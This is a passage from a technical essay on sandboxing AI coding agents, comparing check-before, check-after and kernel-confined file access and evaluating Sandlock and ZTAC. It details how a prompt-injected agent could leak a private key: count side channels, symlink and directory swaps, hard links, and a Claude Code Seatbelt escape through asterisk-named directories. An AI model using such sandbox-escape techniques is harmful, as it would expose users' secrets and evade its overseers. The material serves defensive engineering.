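The harness can also let an action finish and then remove whatever the agent should not see. Suppose Ana's search tool scans her whole home directory and drops every match outside the project before the model receives the list. The text of the dropped matches stays hidden, but the list can still reveal that they exist.

For example, the tool might collect the first 50 matches and then remove those in forbidden files. If many project files contain the search term and the model receives only 47 results, it can infer that three matches were in files it isn't allowed to read. An injected agent could then search for a narrower pattern and check the count again. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so a few hundred well-chosen searches could be enough to recover Ana's 256-bit key.

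The tool should therefore apply the filter before it counts, sorts or shortens the list. Searching only the permitted files is even better, because hidden files then cannot influence the result.

Directory listings need the same treatment, but developers tend to forget them because a listing doesn't open the files it names. Hermetic's *Filesystem Guard*, part of a tool that restricts Python programs, limits which files a program may open but not which names a listing returns. According to its documentation, an attacker may learn that certain files exist. At CleverThis, a reviewer of new file-opening code noticed that the listing tool still followed links after its check, so a swap could expose the names in an outside directory. The developer agreed and opened a separate issue.

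A harness can also scan a tool's output for secrets before passing it to the model. Private keys and many access tokens have recognisable formats, so a scanner can catch an accidental disclosure, such as a program that prints its settings when it crashes. Scanning is much weaker against an injected agent, which can have a program change the form of the data before printing it, so the scanner would have to recognise every form the agent might use.

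### Holding changes for approval

File changes suit this approach better, because the harness can keep them apart from the real files. With copy-on-write, a program reads the original files until it changes one. The system then saves the changed version in a separate layer and leaves the original alone. The program reads its own changed versions from then on, so it can edit a file, compile the project and run the tests as normal. Sandlock, a Linux sandbox, uses this kind of layer. At the end, Ana sees the differences and either applies or discards them.

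OpenClaw's library similarly unpacks an archive into a private directory, then merges the files into the destination through the same checks as any other write, so a link inside the archive cannot redirect the merge. The merge needs these checks because it runs with the harness's full permissions, and an attacker may have chosen the file names.

The harness must apply the same version that Ana approves. If the agent's background script is still running while she reviews the changes, it can alter a file in the layer after she has read it. The harness should stop every process in the sandbox before showing her the changes. It should also check that she has not edited the originals in the meantime, or it may overwrite her work.

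Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer change the real file and offer an undo button, which is much weaker protection than keeping changes in a separate layer. If a change let an attacker log in to Ana's machine with their own key, the attacker could connect before she clicked "undo", and restoring the file would not end the connection.

Even with a proper layer, the reviewer has to catch harmful changes. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, and a harmful line among forty changed files may be harder to spot. A summary written by the same agent can't replace the diff, because an agent compromised by prompt injection would write a reassuring one.

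### What nobody can undo

Discarding the layer reverses every edit and deletion it captured, but it cannot undo a leak. Once a tool has returned Ana's private key and the harness has passed it to the model, the company that runs the model has a copy on its servers, and the model can repeat the key in later tool calls. The harness can delete the message to keep the key out of future requests, but it cannot retrieve the copies already sent. Ana has to assume the key is exposed and replace it.

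Requests to other computers are just as final. An email, payment or upload has taken effect by the time anyone reviews it, although a payment might be refundable. The harness can sometimes hold a request for approval. This works for an email, because the agent can usually continue without a reply. It doesn't work when the agent needs a web page to decide what to do next, because the harness can't generate the server's response the way a copy-on-write layer can show the agent its own edits.

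An audit log records what happened but doesn't prevent or reverse it. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this approach in 1975 as "compromise recording", the idea that reliable evidence of a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate defence. They thought it fitted computers poorly, because an attacker who breaks in may be able to erase the evidence. Ana's log should therefore be stored where the agent cannot write. A log of tool calls will also miss files opened by programs the agent started, unless the kernel or the sandbox records those too. With a good log, Ana can tell which keys to replace, but probably only after someone has used one.

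### When to check afterwards

Open-then-verify is the right choice when the decision depends on the object itself. For example, before OpenClaw's library reads a credential file, it opens the file and checks the owner, permissions, number of hard links and size through the same handle it will read from, because a check by name could describe a different file. On Windows, OpenClaw refuses to read the credential if it cannot verify ownership this way. Open-then-verify is also a reasonable fallback where the kernel cannot confine the opening, provided the tool rejects remote names first, opens without blocking, and never creates or empties a file when opening it.

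Review-then-commit suits edits to a project because nobody can write a rule in advance that separates a good bug fix from a bad one. Ana can judge the finished change, and if she rejects it, she loses only time. But the approach relies on a sandbox that already keeps the agent away from secrets and restricts its network access.

It is better to prevent files outside the workspace from being opened at all. Linux's `openat2` call can refuse such a path while the kernel is still resolving it, so the attempt doesn't create a stray file or activate an outside device.

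## How can an access be confined while it happens?

When the kernel applies the limit while it follows the path, a hostile script has no time to swap anything between the check and the open. Ana's harness needs such limits on its file tool's own opens and on each program the agent starts, and it has to set a program's limits before that program runs any code from the repository.

Mechanisms for confining an access differ mainly in what they attach the limit to. Some attach it to a directory object, which stays the same when someone renames the directory, while others attach it to a path written as text.

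### Walking the path from a held directory

Suppose the agent asks for `src/notes.txt` in Ana's project. The file tool can open the path one component at a time:

1. Before the agent starts, the tool opens `/home/ana/project` and keeps the descriptor.
2. It opens `src` relative to that descriptor, with flags that make the kernel refuse anything except a real directory.
3. It opens `notes.txt` relative to the descriptor for `src`, with a flag that makes the kernel refuse a symbolic link.

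The tool rejects any path that contains "..". If the script replaces `src` with a link before the second step, the kernel refuses to open the link. If the script replaces it afterwards, the tool still has the original directory open and looks for `notes.txt` there. The tool never approves a name first and opens it later. CleverThis chose this method for its agent framework.

The walk makes one system call per path component, which rarely matters. A bigger drawback is that it also refuses harmless links, and some package managers fill a project with them. A tool can support links by reading each link's text and walking that path under the same rules, as the deterministic version by Tsafrir and colleagues does, but the extra code makes mistakes more likely.

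### Limiting a single open with `openat2`

Linux can do the whole walk in one call. The tool passes `openat2` the descriptor of a starting directory, a path and a set of flags that restrict how the kernel resolves that path. These are the ones that matter here, according to *openat2(2)*:

- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step of the lookup leaves the starting directory. It also rejects every absolute symbolic link, even one that leads back into the project.
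- `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the starting directory as the root of the file system, so a link to `/etc/hosts` leads to `etc/hosts` inside the project.
- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses symbolic links anywhere in the path, whereas the older `O_NOFOLLOW` flag covers only the last component.
- `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` refuses the special links under `/proc` that jump straight to an object, which in a container may be an object outside it. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently refuses these too, but the manual warns that this may change and advises programs to set both flags.
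- `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` refuses to cross into another mounted file system.

With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel never opens Ana's key, no matter when the script from the earlier race swaps `notes.txt` for a link to it. The kernel either opens the ordinary file or detects the escape and returns an error.

A ".." in the path is harder for the kernel to handle, because another process may move a directory while the lookup is inside it, changing its parent. If the kernel can't verify that a ".." stayed inside the allowed directory, it returns an error indicating that the caller can try again. A script that kept renaming directories might make the tool fail repeatedly, though without leaking anything, so the tool should give up after a few attempts.

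Linux has had the `openat2` call since version 5.6, but the standard C library still had no function for it in early 2026, so programs have to invoke it directly. A tool that must also run on older kernels or other systems should fall back to the component-by-component walk. Falling back to `realpath` and an ordinary open would bring the race back on those machines. Kernel developers can also get this wrong. An earlier FreeBSD flag of the same kind had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one modelled on Linux's.

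Neither the walk nor `openat2` detects a hard link. If Ana's key has a second name inside the project, the path to that name never leaves the project. Both methods also restrict only the opens that the file tool makes through them, so they have no effect on the script.

### Descriptors as capabilities

A capability is a reference to an object that also carries permission to use it. A file descriptor is close to one, since a program that holds it can use the file without looking up its name. If a program can reach files only through descriptors it was given, it cannot name Ana's key.

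Capsicum, a sandbox that researchers developed for FreeBSD, lets a program open what it needs and then switch itself into capability mode. From then on, the kernel refuses calls that use global names such as `/home/ana/.ssh`. The program can open more files only relative to a directory descriptor it holds, and it can reduce a descriptor's rights, for example to read-only. It cannot leave capability mode, and its child processes start in it.

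WASI, the system interface for WebAssembly programs, applies the same idea outside the kernel. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled code that runs inside another program, the runtime, and cannot make system calls itself. The runtime opens the directories that Ana lists and gives the program a numbered handle for each. To open a file, the program must pass a handle and a relative path. The runtime then looks up the path with its own permissions, so it needs `openat2` or a careful walk, as Ana's file tool does.

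Ordinary software opens its libraries and settings by absolute path, so it fails in capability mode until someone adapts it. A harness developer can write new tools for capability mode, but an agent that has to build someone else's project can't rewrite the compiler and every script first. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) name Capsicum as the closest ancestor of their sandbox, which instead aims to run existing programs unmodified.

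### Giving the program its own file system view

Bubblewrap, a small Linux launcher, uses mount namespaces to confine unmodified programs by changing what their paths lead to. A mount attaches a directory tree at a path, and a mount namespace is a private list of mounts that applies to one group of processes.

1. Bubblewrap asks the kernel for a new namespace, which on most systems it can do from an ordinary account.
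2. It builds an empty root directory and mounts selected real directories in it, each as read-only or writable.
3. It switches the new process to this root, drops the old one and starts the command.

A mount stays attached to the directory its path led to at the moment of mounting, even if someone outside the sandbox later renames that directory. Inside the sandbox, the kernel resolves every path in the private tree. If the harness mounted only the system's programs and libraries and `/home/ana/project`, a link to `/home/ana/.ssh` leads nowhere, because that directory doesn't exist there. The link is still dangerous to any program outside the sandbox that later follows it. GitLab lists a Claude Code flaw of this sort, in which a sandboxed command and the unsandboxed application could together write to places that neither could reach alone.

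How much a bubblewrap sandbox protects depends on its mounts. The code editor Zed turned one on by default for its agent's terminal commands. Zed describes the simplest setup as mounting the host's entire file system read-only, because without that mount the sandbox could not find `echo`. By default, according to Zed's *Sandboxing*, commands can read most of the disk, but they cannot write outside the project and a temporary directory, and cannot use the network without approval.

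With those defaults, a script could read Ana's key and print it, and the harness would pass the output to the model's provider. Zed stops commands from sending data out directly but leaves the private data readable. A stricter list of mounts would also stop the read, but someone would have to work out which directories each build tool needs.

Bubblewrap also depends on unprivileged namespaces, a kernel feature that attackers have repeatedly used to reach kernel bugs. Ubuntu has therefore restricted them since version 23.10, and some users have to install an extra security profile before bubblewrap will work. An older variant of bubblewrap avoids the restriction by running its setup as administrator, but Zed won't use it because its arguments come partly from text that the model influenced. If Zed can't create a sandbox, it may run the command without one and put a warning in the tool's output.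 This fallback would help an attacker who has taken over the model.

Two kinds of access get around the mounts. A hard link that is already in the project still gives access to its file, but the script can't create a new one to Ana's key because Linux refuses hard links between separate mounts. A process also keeps any file descriptor it inherited, so the harness has to close its own open files before starting the command.

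### Landlock

Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, leaves the file system view alone and limits what a process may do with it. A process sets the limit on itself, without administrator rights:

1. It creates a ruleset that names the kinds of access to control, such as reading, writing or creating files.
2. For each permitted directory, it opens the directory and gives the kernel the descriptor along with the rights to grant beneath it.
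3. It applies the ruleset to itself and then starts the untrusted program.

The kernel now denies every listed kind of access that no rule grants. Child processes inherit the ruleset, and a process can add restrictions but never remove them.

When the script opens a file, the kernel follows the path as usual, then checks the file it reached and each parent directory in turn for a rule that grants the access. If `notes.txt` links to the key, the kernel starts this check in `/home/ana/.ssh`, finds no such rule, and refuses access. Each rule is attached to a directory object, so it still applies if the directory is renamed.

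Landlock rules can only grant access, at least in the versions that Wang and Zheng use (interface versions 6 and 7). If Ana gives the agent access to her project folder, she can't exclude the one file in it that holds a database password. She could grant access to every other file and folder in the project separately, but then the agent couldn't create new files at the top level. Bubblewrap handles this case easily by mounting an empty file over the password file.

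A hard link in the workspace to a file outside it gets past Landlock, because the kernel checks the rules on the directories above the path that the program used. To stop a process from creating such a link itself, Landlock blocks linking or moving files between directories unless a rule permits it, and even then the file cannot gain access rights.

Landlock needs a recent kernel, and the rules it supports depend on its version. It began with filesystem rules. Landlock version 4 added rules for TCP ports, and version 6, in Linux 6.12, added limits on signals and on one kind of local socket. The network rules don't cover host names or, through version 6, UDP.

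### Seatbelt

On macOS, agents generally use Seatbelt, the kernel sandbox that Apple's own software relies on. The harness writes a profile, a list of rules that allow or deny operations such as writing a file, and starts the command under it. A rule can cover one exact path, everything under a directory, or every path that matches a pattern (a regular expression). The kernel applies the rules to the file's resolved location at the moment of access, so the command can't use a symbolic link to get around them.

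Seatbelt can deny one file within an allowed directory, which Landlock cannot. But its rules match file paths, so a second path to the same file can fall under a different rule. Apple has deprecated the command-line tool that starts these sandboxes and has published little about the rule language.

Sandbox profiles have to cover more than files. Zed's profile allows only the system services that development tools need and blocks those that could launch a process outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record audio. Anthropic sandboxes Claude Code with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and the limits also apply to any script or subprocess that a command starts.

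### Putting another kernel in between

Bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt all rely on the same kernel that Ana's own programs use, so an attacker with a suitable kernel bug can escape from any of them. Google's gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program. It handles most of the confined program's system calls itself and needs comparatively little from the real kernel. Wang and Zheng note that this slows system calls and can break build tools that depend on subtle kernel behaviour.

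A small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, isolates the program further by giving it a complete Linux kernel on simulated hardware. To escape, the program would have to break the software that simulates the hardware. It can't access files that Ana hasn't put on the virtual disk.

But she does want the agent to edit her project, so the harness can either copy the project in and the result out, or share the directory through a helper on the host. The helper opens real files for a possibly hostile machine, so it has to confine each open as described above. Willison (2026), summarising Anthropic's account, reports that the company uses gVisor for Claude.ai and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop agent.

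### Sandlock: which decisions belong in the kernel

None of these mechanisms can act on something that becomes known only while the program runs. For example, installing a project's packages needs the network but running its tests usually doesn't, and one fixed set of rules would have to allow network access for both. Sandlock has the kernel enforce the rules that Ana can state in advance, and a supervisor process outside the sandbox decides the rest.

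At start-up, Sandlock creates a child process and first uses Landlock to apply the file, TCP port and local communication rules to it. Sandlock then installs a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call to allow it, block it, or pause it and notify the supervisor. The child starts the untrusted program only after the supervisor is attached. Sandlock will not run on a kernel older than 6.12, because weaker rules might give Ana a false sense of safety.

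The filter can't judge paths. It sees the number of the call and its raw arguments, but a path argument is only the address of some text in the program's memory. The supervisor can read that text, which makes it tempting to have the supervisor check the path and let the call continue. That would recreate the old race inside the program's memory:

1. One thread of the program asks to open `project/notes.txt`, and the kernel pauses it.
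2. The supervisor reads the path, finds it acceptable and tells the kernel to continue.
3. Before the kernel resumes, a second thread overwrites the text with the path to another file.
4. The kernel reads the path again and opens the other file.

Even if the path text stayed the same, the script could still swap the file it points to. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Tal Garfinkel catalogued hazards of this kind in 2003. For files, they address the problem by leaving path rules to Landlock and keeping path text out of the events that the supervisor evaluates.

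For network connections, the supervisor never lets the original call continue. It copies the destination address once, checks the copy, and uses that same copy to make the connection itself on the program's socket. It also confirms that the paused thread still exists, in case its ID now belongs to another process.

The supervisor can't start a new program on another program's behalf, because the call that does so replaces the memory of the process that makes it. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could alter that memory, reads the call's arguments, and lets the call go ahead. If the system doesn't let it freeze those threads and processes, Sandlock refuses the call.

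The harness can attach its own function to these events and withdraw network access for the rest of the run when it detects the test runner starting. Wang and Zheng stress that the arguments are only a signal, since hostile code can rename a tool or write its own. A script that installs and attacks in one step, without launching anything recognisable, would keep whatever access the install had.

### Copy-on-write and stages in Sandlock

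Sandlock's copy-on-write layer also runs through the supervisor, which intercepts calls that open, create, rename or delete files and redirects the changes. When the program lists a directory, the supervisor merges the changed entries with the originals. The layer needs neither administrator rights nor a mount namespace. An alternative back end, BranchFS, handles copy-on-write inside a dedicated file system, which avoids sending each call through the supervisor.

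Copying the path text protects the supervisor if the program's memory changes, but not if a directory is moved on disk. Any supervisor that opens files for a confined program must therefore also restrict how it opens them, and `openat2` is the natural choice.

Ana can also split a task into stages joined by pipes, each with its own limits. In the paper's example, one stage reads a private data file and a second, which cannot open the file, converts the text to capitals. An agent designer could similarly deny the network to the stage that reads untrusted text, so that no stage has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The kernel enforces this separation, but Wang and Zheng concede that a hijacked stage still controls what it sends down the pipe. The designer must also split the task so that each stage can still do its work.

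Resource limits are weaker. The supervisor counts processes and adds up the memory a program requests, which catches a runaway build. Wang and Zheng recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource controls, for code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. The two treat kernel bugs and side channels as out of scope, and they still prefer a small virtual machine when hostile users share hardware.

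### What Sandlock costs

Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock against Docker containers and against no sandbox, using one inexpensive six-core machine with Linux 6.18. Their long-running test program was Redis, an in-memory database.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
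| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Redis 99th-percentile delay | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Round trip for a 256-byte message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The difference an agent's user would notice is start-up time. At 40 commands a minute, Sandlock would add about 0.2 seconds of waiting per minute and Docker more than ten. The Docker figure assumes a new container for every command, and a harness that kept one container running would avoid much of the delay.

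The Redis figures are less informative about agents because Redis ran under Sandlock's default static rules, where the kernel does nearly all the work and the supervisor is mostly idle. When the supervisor handles every message, as in the last row of the table, it adds about 35 microseconds per message, which is negligible next to the time a language model call takes.

The delay could matter for files, however. With the default copy-on-write layer, each open goes through the supervisor. If that took a similar 35 microseconds, a package installation with 50,000 opens would take nearly two seconds longer. The paper doesn't report timings for such an installation, although it is a more typical job for a coding agent than serving a database.

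Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the rules, and Sandlock behaved as the policy required in all of them. Among other things, it blocked reads and writes outside the permitted directories, refused a connection to an unlisted host and stopped one stage from reading another's data. The checks show that the rules work when a program openly tries to break them. They did not test a program that races or attacks the supervisor, which is how the file tools discussed earlier failed.

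### A directory swapped before the sandbox starts

A sandbox can enforce its limits perfectly and still have the wrong limits, because some program outside it has to turn Ana's wishes into mounts or rules. Zed describes an attack on this step. In terms of Ana's project, it would go as follows:

1. The agent can already write to `/home/ana/project`. It asks for write access to `project/build`, which seems harmless, and Ana approves.
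2. Meanwhile, a second agent working in parallel replaces `project/build` with a symbolic link to `/home/ana`.
3. Zed passes the approved path to bubblewrap, which follows the link and mounts Ana's whole home directory as writable.

The attacker could then add their own key to the list of keys allowed to log in to her machine. Step 2 is possible even though neither agent can write to her home directory, because creating a link requires no permission on its target. Zed says its sandbox detects this attack and doesn't run the command. It does not report anyone having carried out the attack.

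Zed estimates the window at a few hundred microseconds, about the time it takes to start a process, and notes that an attacker can retry and may be able to widen it. The window seems to be measured from Ana's click. Without the safeguard, it would also include the time she spent reading the prompt.

The defence is to tie the approval to the directory itself. Zed opens the path, checks that it contains no links, and keeps the descriptor open. The kernel identifies each file or directory by a record called an inode. While the descriptor is open, the kernel cannot reuse the directory's inode, so Zed can tell whether the path still leads to the directory the user saw.

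Holding a descriptor to a directory pins that directory on ordinary Linux file systems. On Windows, Zed's sandbox runs inside WSL, a Linux layer that presents the Windows drive much like a network share. A descriptor held on that drive pins the Linux side's record of the directory, but not necessarily the underlying Windows directory. Zed's developers couldn't exploit this gap in their tests, but they also found no documentation that rules it out, so they warn users whose projects are on the Windows drive.

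### Protecting a file that does not exist yet

A rule bound to an object can't be applied until the object exists. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a resulting flaw in Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox on Linux. The sandbox made one of the project's settings files read-only but left another unprotected if it was missing at start-up. Code inside the sandbox could create that file and put a command in it, and Claude Code would run the command with the user's full permissions when it next started.

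Zed has a similar gap. It normally makes a project's `.git` directory read-only because Git can run programs named there, but if the directory doesn't exist when the sandbox starts, the agent can create one. A harness can close such gaps by creating an empty placeholder before it starts the sandbox and mounting it read-only, provided its developers know every name that needs protecting.

Seatbelt avoids the problem because a rule can deny access to a path even if no file exists there yet. However, the harness must translate paths into rule text correctly.

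### When a path becomes a pattern

Sood's *Claude Code Sandbox Escape on macOS* describes a failure of that translation, which the security firm CodeAnt AI found in July 2026. Claude Code lets sandboxed commands write to the current project, so it adds the project's path to the Seatbelt profile. Some of its settings also accept patterns, in which `**` stands for any sequence of characters. The code that built the profile looked for wildcards to decide whether it had a path or a pattern. But macOS allows asterisks in directory names, so if the project's directory had `**` in its name, Claude Code treated its path as a pattern and wrote a rule that also matched neighbouring directories.

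CodeAnt's researchers tested four directory names. The first three tests differed only in the name, while the fourth also aimed at a different neighbouring project:

- With an ordinary name, the sandbox blocked the write to a neighbouring project.
- With asterisks in the name, the command could create a settings directory next door. A separate rule that protects settings files still stopped it from writing the file.
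- With a more elaborate name, the translation distorted the protective rule as well, and the command wrote the settings file.
- With a still broader pattern, it could do the same to an unrelated project in the same parent directory.

In the last two cases, the settings file contained a command. Claude Code ran it outside the sandbox when the user next opened the neighbouring project, before contacting the model. Neither case involved a race or a link, and Seatbelt correctly enforced the rule it received.

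The attack worked only if the user had the sandbox on, with automatic approval for sandboxed commands, and had already trusted both projects. The oddly named directory would probably have arrived in an archive, because an ordinary `git clone` doesn't normally choose such a name. These conditions make the attack a less likely way to lose a key than the link attacks, but a project template or a bug report sent as a zip file could contain such a directory.

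The flaw affected at least versions 2.1.214 and 2.1.215. According to Sood, Anthropic confirmed it within two days and rated it 7.7 out of 10 (high severity). Sood's account lists the fixed version and the public advisory as to be determined. CodeAnt sells security testing, so it has a reason to play up its finding, but the four-way comparison is careful evidence, particularly the second case, which confirms that the sandbox was on and the protective rule was working.

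It proposes keeping paths and patterns as separate types in the code and writing every real directory into the profile as a literal path. Landlock avoids this mistake by design because a program grants access by passing the kernel a descriptor for an open directory, so there is no path text to misread as a pattern.

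## Which design stops more attacks, and at what cost?

Of the three designs, confine-during-access stops the most attacks. It doesn't stop all of them, though, and stricter versions interfere with ordinary development work.

The table follows one request by Ana's agent to read a file, in which an attacker is trying to get her private key. Here, check-before-access tests the resolved path, and check-after-access tests the open descriptor. Confine-during-access uses `openat2` for the file tool and runs scripts in a sandbox where they can read only the project and system programs.

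| Condition | Check-before-access | Check-after-access | Confine-during-access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path uses ".." to reach the key | Blocked | Key already opened, contents withheld | Blocked |
| A symbolic link in the project points to the key | Blocked | Key already opened, contents withheld | Blocked |
| A script swaps the file for a link during the request | **Leaks** on some attempts | Contents withheld, though the key may already be open | Blocked |
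| The key has a second name (hard link) in the project | **Leaks** | **Leaks** | **Leaks** |
| A script that the agent started reads the key | **Leaks** | **Leaks** | Blocked |

The designs differ most clearly in the last row. Check-before-access and check-after-access are both part of the file tool, so a script that opens files directly bypasses them. A sandbox around the script helps only if it limits reading. Zed's default doesn't, so it would leak here too.

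The hard link gets through everywhere unless the tool refuses all files with more than one name.

### ZTAC: deciding about the object

These outcomes follow from how the mechanisms work. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran similar attacks against working software, including his own system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). ZTAC makes each decision about the object that an operation will actually use, and then uses only that object. Paths, command lines and approval prompts are only names, and an attacker can often make a name lead to a different object.

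ZTAC has two main parts. The *cell* is a kernel sandbox around the whole agent, including the harness. The agent inside can load its own software and connect to one local socket, but it cannot read the project's files, use the network or start programs. The *broker*, a trusted program at the other end of the socket, does these things for it. A read goes like this:

1. The cell sends a request signed with its own cryptographic key. The broker checks the signature and rejects copies of earlier requests.
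2. The broker follows every link in the path and notes the file's real location, its inode and how many names it has.
3. It applies the policy to the real location. It refuses files outside the workspace and holds some requests, such as reading a password file, until a person approves them.
4. It logs the decision, then walks to the file from the workspace directory one component at a time, refusing links.
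5. It compares the inode of the opened file with the one from step 2 and returns the contents only if they match.

ZTAC checks before a file access, enforces a limit during it, and checks again afterwards. If a file has more than one name, the broker holds the read for approval.

The broker runs each program the agent requests inside a Seatbelt sandbox, with rules generated from the same policy. The program can use most of the workspace, but it has no network access and cannot start other programs. Nobody can approve an access while a program is running, so the sandbox denies any access the broker would have held for approval.

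### Seventy-four attacks

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks, each with a test for whether it had achieved the attacker's goal. A test might, for example, look for a planted secret in a server's log or check whether a file outside the workspace had changed. The tests did not rely on the broker's own account of what it had blocked. All 74 attacks succeeded against an agent with no restrictions, so an attack's failure against a defended agent is evidence that the defence worked.

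He then ran them against four other configurations. The first was an allowlist that checks the text of paths, Git commands and host names. The second added a sandbox like those deployed agents use for commands, which lets programs read the whole disk but write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, and gives them no network access. The third was ZTAC without the cell, and the fourth was the full system. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, with the number held for review in brackets.

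| Type of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC without the cell | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Planting files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Forging or replaying requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
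| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12 (13)** | **2 (14)** |

Five of these attacks closely match the conditions in the first table. The allowlist stopped only the ".." path, and adding the command sandbox made no difference to the other four. The file tool ran outside that sandbox and followed links, while scripts inside it could read the key directly. Full ZTAC blocked four of the five and held the hard link for review. (In that test the hard link led to a password file within the workspace, not to a key outside it.)

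Commey also reproduced ten published incidents, including the GhostApproval attack on coding assistants. The allowlist alone failed to stop any of them, and the allowlist with the command sandbox failed to stop six. ZTAC blocked seven and held three.

The cell matters because of the ten attacks that bypass the broker. Without it, the agent could read the key directly from disk, or approve its own request by editing the file of pending approvals. The cell is therefore needed to meet Anderson's condition that a reference monitor must always be invoked.

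Comparing 56 with 2 somewhat overstates ZTAC's advantage. The command sandbox was never meant to stop 29 of the 74 attacks, which are in the rows for planted files, forged requests, misused approvals and bypassing the broker. The gap is still large for the other 45, of which the command sandbox failed to stop 27 and ZTAC failed to stop 2. Attacks that forge requests or bypass the broker also assume that the attacker controls the harness's own code, which a poisoned README does not achieve by itself.

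Both attacks that got past ZTAC sent a disguised secret to an address that the policy allows. The 14 attacks held for approval are a less certain success, because the outcome depends on the reviewer. When Commey removed the approval step and let these requests run, 13 of the 14 succeeded. ZTAC gives reviewers a better chance of catching an attack by showing the real target. If the agent asks for `config.txt` and that is a link to a password file, the approval prompt names the password file.

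### The directory swap

In one attack, a script leaves a background process running that replaces a workspace directory with a link to the home directory while the agent reads through it. ZTAC's component-by-component walk rejects the link, and its ban on starting other programs prevents the script from leaving a background process to make the swap.

Commey ran ten trials of each variant, using a 2.8-second window for the read. The attack succeeded in all ten trials with both defences removed, and in none with one or both in place. Ten failures alone would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The better reason for confidence is that either defence should make the attack impossible, and the trials mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

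Protection for writes is a little weaker. The broker checks the file it is about to replace and then renames the new version over it, which takes two system calls. No program the agent started can run between them, but Ana's editor can. Commey doesn't claim protection against changes from outside ZTAC.

### Eight flaws in a careful design

While building the attacks and reviewing his code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that his existing tests had missed:

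1. An approval covered the wording of a request but not the file. The agent could get approval to read a harmless file through a link, then point the link at a secret.
2. An approval for a Git commit did not cover the changes waiting to go into it, so the agent could add a backdoor afterwards.
3. The broker refused a link only at the end of a path, which allowed the directory swap.
4. A script could write a file in an ordinary directory and then rename the directory to a protected name.
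5. The rules distinguished between upper and lower case when the agent created a file, but the Mac's file system did not.
6. A setting meant to disable external comparison programs broke Git's ordinary `diff` command.
7. A specially chosen file name could become part of the Seatbelt profile and loosen it, much as asterisks in a directory name did in Claude Code.
8. The broker held direct reads of a file with a hard link, but a program that it started could read the same file.

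Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each. The sixth was an ordinary bug, but the other seven were mismatches between name and object of the kind ZTAC is designed to prevent. Commey had studied these failures closely and still made the same mistakes in a few thousand lines of code, so developers who have thought about them less are likely to make them too.

Removing defences one at a time also showed how much they overlap. Without the component walk, no additional attack succeeded, because the ban on new processes still blocked the swap. Dropping the path rules from the program sandbox let seven more attacks succeed, because confining programs to the workspace doesn't protect the secrets inside it.

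### What ZTAC prevents Ana from doing

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows. The ordinary operations triggered 8 approval prompts, all of which a simulated reviewer accepted. The allowlist completed every operation and workflow, with or without the command sandbox.

The three failed workflows were creating a Python virtual environment, running a build that starts another program, and committing edited files without staging them first. The build failure is the most serious because compilers, test runners and package managers routinely start other programs, so many real projects would not build under ZTAC. Commey calls the ban on starting other programs blunt. Lifting it would require a guarantee that every process ends when the request that started it ends, which he says Linux's cgroups can provide.

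The hard-link rule could be just as disruptive. The broker won't start any program while even one file in the workspace has a second name, so the agent couldn't run anything in a project whose package manager shares libraries through hard links.

The delays matter much less. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly to save a record to disk that prevents the request from being replayed. ZTAC adds 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to starting a program, compared with about 5 for Sandlock on a different machine. At 40 commands a minute, ZTAC would add less than a second per minute. Reading many files individually is slower. One client can do about 200 small reads a second, so an agent would need around 50 seconds to read 10,000 files, although it could instead run a Python script that reads them directly within its sandbox.

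### How far to trust the result

Commey, the paper's only author, designed the system, the attacks and the tests of success. He says extending the attack suite kept revealing new ways to disguise a file. ZTAC's 2 losses out of 74 therefore don't estimate how often it would fail against someone else's attacks. An independent team's attempt to break the fixed version would provide much stronger evidence. Commey says the code and raw results are public, so another team could do this.

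The prototype also runs only on macOS. Commey tested it against attacks in one small Python project, using scripts rather than a real agent. He hasn't built a Linux version and expects the program sandbox to be difficult there because Landlock cannot exclude one file from an allowed directory. The command sandbox in the comparison is his approximation of commercial ones, so the 56 losses do not measure any particular product.

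The ranking of the configurations is more believable than the numbers. The mechanism behind each step up from the allowlist explains why it blocks attacks, and the five cases that match the first table came out as the earlier analysis predicts.

### Combining a guard with a sandbox

Many products put a guard in front of the tools to check each call the model proposes and allow or block it. When the model tries to upload something, the guard can check the text to be sent, while a sandbox can detect only a connection to an address. When the model requests a file, the guard has only the requested path, while the sandbox can act on the file that the path leads to.

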